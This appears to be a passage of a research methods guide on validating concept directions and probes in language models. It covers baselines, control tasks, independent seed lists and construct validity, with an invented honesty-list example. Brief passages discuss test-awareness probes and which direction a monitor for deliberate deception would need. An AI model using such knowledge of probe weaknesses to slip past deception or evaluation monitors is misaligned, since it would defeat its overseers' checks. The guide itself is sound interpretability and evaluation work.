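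Noël links this to a fallacy that Clark described in 1973, in which researchers analyse a sample of stimuli as though it contained every stimulus of interest. Antoniak and Mimno noticed the same gap in bias evaluations, which sometimes include permutation tests but rarely compare different seed lists.

### Compare with random words and random directions

Random baselines show how much of a result would appear with no concept behind it. Random word lists, matched with the real ones for frequency and number of tokens, are a fairer baseline than random directions. Activations vary far more in some dimensions than in others, so directions from two unrelated word lists can agree much better than random directions do. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, so comparing a cosine of 0.3 with random directions can make it look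 more impressive than it is.

The baseline must go through the same search as the real direction. Test-awareness probes are usually scored by the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Even a random direction gets a positive score this way, because the score comes from the layer where its AUROC happens to be farthest from 0.5. The standard test set also uses synthetic multiple-choice questions as the evaluation items and real user requests as the others. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

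In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared steering along a correctness direction with steering along a random direction and along a random direction from which they had removed any overlap with the correctness direction. An untrained network is another useful baseline for probes. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks with random weights and found that a linear probe could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

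Beating these baselines shows only that the direction carries some information, which could still be about formality.

### Use a control task

A control task measures how well a probe could do by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes that predict a word's part of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in all sentences, so a probe could only learn the tags by recognising individual words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

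| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the accuracy of the second is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

To check whether a probe is memorising its seed words, the researcher can give each word a random label, put it in several sentences, and train the probe on some of those sentences and test it on the others. High accuracy then means that the probe has memorised the labels of individual words. This control is uninformative if the test sentences contain only new words, because no probe can predict a random label for a word it has not seen. The control matters less for a difference-in-means probe, which has little capacity to memorise.

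Later work questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, and argued for choosing the more accurate probe even if its selectivity is low. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's representations as well as the probe, so it is unsafe to compare selectivity between models or layers.

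A newer version of the control measures how much a probe gains from one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on states from different positions in a model's written reasoning. The outcome they predict is more common at early positions, so a probe could use position to predict it. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position remains useful. A researcher probing for honesty could likewise shuffle the labels of texts within each topic to see how much a probe gains from topic alone.

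### Build the direction from an independent list

The most direct test is to have someone who has not seen the first list write a new one from a written definition of the concept. The researcher then rebuilds the direction from the new list, keeping everything else fixed. The last step is to measure the cosine between the two directions and compare their scores on the same test texts and, if relevant, their steering effects.

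The cosine needs correcting for sampling error. If c is the cosine between the two directions, and a₁ and a₂ are the agreements that resampling predicts for each list, the cosine without sampling error is about

c / √(a₁a₂)

If c = 0.40 and a₁ and a₂ are both 0.67, the corrected value is 0.60. Sampling error therefore explains part of the gap, and the rest is a real difference between the lists. The correction is unreliable when a₁ or a₂ is small or poorly estimated.

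A practical alternative is to swap the directions from the two lists and measure how much performance drops, as Maheswaran and Desarkar did with emotion directions. A successful swap supports using either direction as a detector, but it doesn't show that the two are the same vector. The lists also have to be independent, and they hardly are if both writers ask the same language model for honesty words.

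### Hold out a whole source or wording

Scherbakov and colleagues ran this check by leaving out one language, genre or generator at a time. The same method works for a dataset, an author or a phrasing. A test on random items from the same source is much easier to pass, as Jayabahu's two truth probes showed when both passed one and then disagreed on new trials.

Cho and colleagues trained probes to detect correct answers on one of five question-and-answer datasets and tested them on the others. The AUROC was 0.39 to 0.66, close to guessing. Joint training on several datasets raised it to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A joint probe passes this check only if it works on a dataset left out of its training, and success on one such dataset doesn't guarantee success on another.

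### Divide the variance among the choices

When several choices could affect the result, the researcher can measure it for every combination of them and calculate how much of the variation each choice explains. This allows a direct comparison between the effect of the seed words and the effect of the model, the texts or the method.

Noël did this for four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the test-awareness score. Much of the rest arose because the ranking of the models changed with the wording. The correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82 when Noël changed only the ordinary-use wording.

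Leaving out smaller terms, the reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×wording / n_wordings + V_model×text / n_texts)

where each V is a variance and each n is the number of wordings or texts in the average. More texts reduce only the last term. In Noël's data, reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one sample of texts. With unlimited texts it would rise to 0.021, and with unlimited wordings to 0.541.

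These shares apply only to the range of choices tested, as does the 70.6% that Natarajan and colleagues attribute to the instruction pair. Noël's four models had very similar scores after averaging over wordings, and a more varied set would have raised the share attributed to the choice of model. Noël also tried 12 versions of the method that all fitted the published descriptions, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

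### An example with moral judgments

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) applied several of these checks to moral judgments by eight models in six languages. The study used the models' answers, not their activations, so it has no concept directions. But researchers face the same problem of choosing words, because they can ask whether an act was wrong or right, or whether the model opposes or supports it.

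They used four such pairs per language (three in Japanese) and up to 105 short stories. Each question had two versions, one with a word from the pair and the other with its opposite. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of answers that condemn the act under the two versions, the judgment is (q₁ + q₂)/2 and the bias from the wording is (q₁ − q₂)/2. A tendency to answer "no" raises one share and lowers the other, so the average cancels much of the effect.

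When the models chose between two full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", one model's judgments of the stories with two different word pairs had a median correlation of 0.82. The correlation was only somewhat lower, at 0.72, between two models given the same pair. Both correlations are high partly because every model condemns the clear violations and accepts the harmless acts. Some of the difference between pairs is a difference in meaning, because someone can oppose an act without calling it wrong.

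Averaging over several pairs makes a result depend less on which pairs were chosen. If the pairs were interchangeable, an average over four would correlate at about 0.95 with an average over four others. Huang and colleagues also left out each pair in turn and repeated one of their main analyses, which compares a model's distinctive judgments across languages. This took 22 runs for 23 pairs because they removed the English and French pairs for "incorrect" together. They plot every run beside the full result.

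### Agreement with the right things

Du and colleagues separate three kinds of reliability: agreement between repeated measurements, between scoring rules, and among the words on one list. A measure can have all three and still not be valid, because a valid measure must also capture the intended property. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that psychologists call this property a construct, meaning a quantity such as openness to experience that nobody can measure directly.

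Convergent validity means that different measures of the same concept agree. Discriminant validity means that they agree more with each other than with measures of other concepts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) takes both from a 1959 framework by Campbell and Fiske, which also checks whether measures of different concepts agree too well because they share a method. Two honesty directions from different seed lists should resemble each other more than either resembles a politeness direction. If honesty and politeness directions from one story generator are more alike than two honesty directions from different generators, the generator affects the directions more than the concept does.

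Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows algebraically why accuracy cannot replace this comparison. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let N be the same for an unwanted property, and take the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every text with the concept scores at least 1, and every text without it scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays the same.

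Klein tested this with restaurant reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed in 90% of the training examples. For service probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Replacing neutral words with synonyms moved the scores very little. Training on reviews in which opinions of the food and the service were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect of food opinions on service scores.

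A researcher can also choose a better probe without rewriting any texts. Klein selected probes by their accuracy on development texts where the concept and the unwanted property disagree. For the restaurant reviews, this lowered the average shift in Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 of the gap, while AUROC fell by 0.012. The method works only for properties that the researcher has named and labelled.

### Two honesty lists, from start to finish

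In an invented example, two colleagues receive the same definition of honesty and each write eight words, arranged in four pairs, without seeing the other's list. The model's activations have three entries, which stand for sincerity, factual accuracy and formality. Each pair gives an activation difference:

| List A | Difference | List B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest–dishonest | (1.0, 0.4, 0.0) | accurate–inaccurate | (0.0, 1.2, 0.2) |
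| truthful–lying | (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) | correct–wrong | (0.0, 1.0, 0.0) |
| sincere–insincere | (1.2, 0.0, 0.0) | factual–fabricated | (0.6, 1.0, 0.2) |
| candid–evasive | (1.0, 0.0, 0.2) | veracious–fibbing | (1.0, 0.4, 2.0) |

The researcher computes a difference-in-means direction for each list, and uses a separate list to compute a formality direction, (0, 0, 1). Leaving out one pair at a time hardly changes list A's direction. In list B, removing veracious–fibbing lowers the cosine with the full direction to 0.89, while removing any other pair leaves it at 0.98 or above. List B's direction is also almost as similar to the formality direction as to list A's. The researcher replaces veracious–fibbing with true–false, whose difference is (0.2, 1.2, 0.0), and keeps a record of the original.

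| | List A | List B | List B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1.0, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.9, 0.6) | (0.2, 1.1, 0.1) |
| Cosine with list A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Cosine with formality | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Lowest cosine with one pair left out | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The revision makes list B less like list A, because the pair it removed, veracious–fibbing, was also the one most closely related to sincerity. If the researcher had edited the list to maximise agreement, they would have kept the faulty pair.

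The next step is to score five test texts. The number in brackets is the rank:

| Text | Activation | List A | List B | List B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere true statement | (1, 1, 0) | 1.24 (1) | 1.13 (1) | 1.16 (1) |
| Honest mistake | (1, −1, 0) | 0.67 (2) | −0.43 (4) | −0.80 (3) |
| True but meant to mislead | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.67 (3) | 0.43 (2) | 0.80 (2) |
| Lie in formal language | (−1, −1, 2) | −1.05 (4) | −0.09 (3) | −0.98 (4) |
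| Lie in plain language | (−1, −1, 0) | −1.24 (5) | −1.13 (5) | −1.16 (5) |

All three directions score the true statement above both lies, so a test with only those texts would give each an AUROC of 1. The claim that the activations separate sincere truths from lies survives the change of list, but the formal lie ranked high under the original list B because of one pair, so that result does not survive.

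List A and the revised list B still disagree about the honest mistake and the misleading truth. Neither list depends on a single pair or resembles formality, so list A probably measures mostly sincerity and the revised list B mostly accuracy. The researcher can report a sincerity direction and an accuracy direction, but has no basis for calling either one "the honesty direction". A monitor for deliberate deception would need list A, because the revised list B gives a high score to a true statement meant to mislead.

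The rank correlation with list A rises from 0.7 to 0.9 after the revision, although the cosine falls. The two measures can therefore point in opposite directions, and in general they support these conclusions:

| Cosine between lists | Rankings | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | Either list works for texts like these, though both may share an error |
| High | Different | The texts vary strongly in something on which the lists differ, which needs identifying first |
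| Low | Similar | Both lists detect a difference between these texts, but angles and steering effects may hold for one list only |
| Low | Different | The result belongs to a particular list and not to the concept |

"High" here means close to the agreement that resampling predicts for lists of that length.

### When the lists disagree

In a real model, the researcher has to infer why two lists give different results. A bad list tends to have one or two items with a large influence, or to produce a direction with an unexpectedly high cosine similarity to the direction for something like formality or length. The researcher should discard a list only if they can name its fault without referring to the result.

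If a concept has several parts, each list should be internally consistent and do best on its own kind of case. Texts that separate the parts, such as honest mistakes, are the best test. Sometimes only one part survives. Van der Ben and colleagues found pleasantness with both story collections but intensity clearly with only one, and the pleasantness result can stand without the intensity result.

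A third possibility is that the model has no single direction for the concept. It would be evidence for this if the directions from many carefully written lists agreed no better than those from random word lists, even after correcting for sampling error. The researcher should try other layers and token positions before concluding this. Even if none of them gives a consistent direction, the model could still represent the concept in a form that one direction cannot capture. Noël's directions are an intermediate case. About 27% of their variance was common to all 36 wordings, and most of the rest was specific to the evaluation wording or the ordinary-use wording. Averaging over many wordings would keep the common part, which could still include surface features that all the wordings share.

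### Cost, and choosing the list afterwards

For a short word list, these checks add little computation, since a difference in means needs no training. Noël ran ten models with all 36 wordings on a single graphics card with 17 gigabytes of memory. At the price that Scherbakov and colleagues paid, generating a second set of 2,000 stories for one concept pair would cost about 50 cents. Writing independent lists and labelling difficult test texts takes more human effort. A researcher with little time should write one independent list and label a few texts that contain the concept without its likely confusions, or the reverse, before running thousands of permutations on the original words.

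Testing several lists also gives a researcher more chances to pick a favourable one. In Noël's design, 21 of the 36 wordings gave a positive correlation between score and model size and 15 gave a negative one. A researcher who tried three wordings at random would get both signs 75% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the lists and the main comparison in advance and reporting every result. Choosing a list is legitimate when the purpose is to build the best detector, as long as the reported accuracy is measured on texts that were not used to choose the list.

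Critics can also choose a list that makes a result fail, since almost any result will fail on a careless enough list. Researchers should therefore set the rules for an acceptable list before they see the results. These rules might require matched word frequency, no ambiguous words and a written definition of the concept.

### What a paper should report

Noël asks for the score of every wording, variation on both sides of the contrast, and a content-free direction scored in the same way. Klein asks researchers who claim that a direction measures a concept to name the properties it could confuse with that concept and to test for each of them. Together with the checks above, this suggests that a paper should contain:

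- the definition of the concept and every seed word, pair, prompt and contrast text, with the reason for choosing them and any items dropped
- the generated texts or the direction vectors themselves, so that others can recompute the results
- the model version, numerical precision, layer, token position, averaging, baseline, construction method and number of samples
- how many lists the researchers tried, and the result for each one, including the worst
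- the cosine between lists next to the agreement expected from sampling error alone
- scores and rankings on a shared set of test texts, including texts from a source that played no part in building the direction
- the mean and spread of the random baselines, scored with the same search over layers
- a statement of which claims held with every list and which held with only some

If a paper tests only one list, its title and abstract should name the direction after what that list contains, for example "a direction derived from instructions to lie", rather than after the whole concept.
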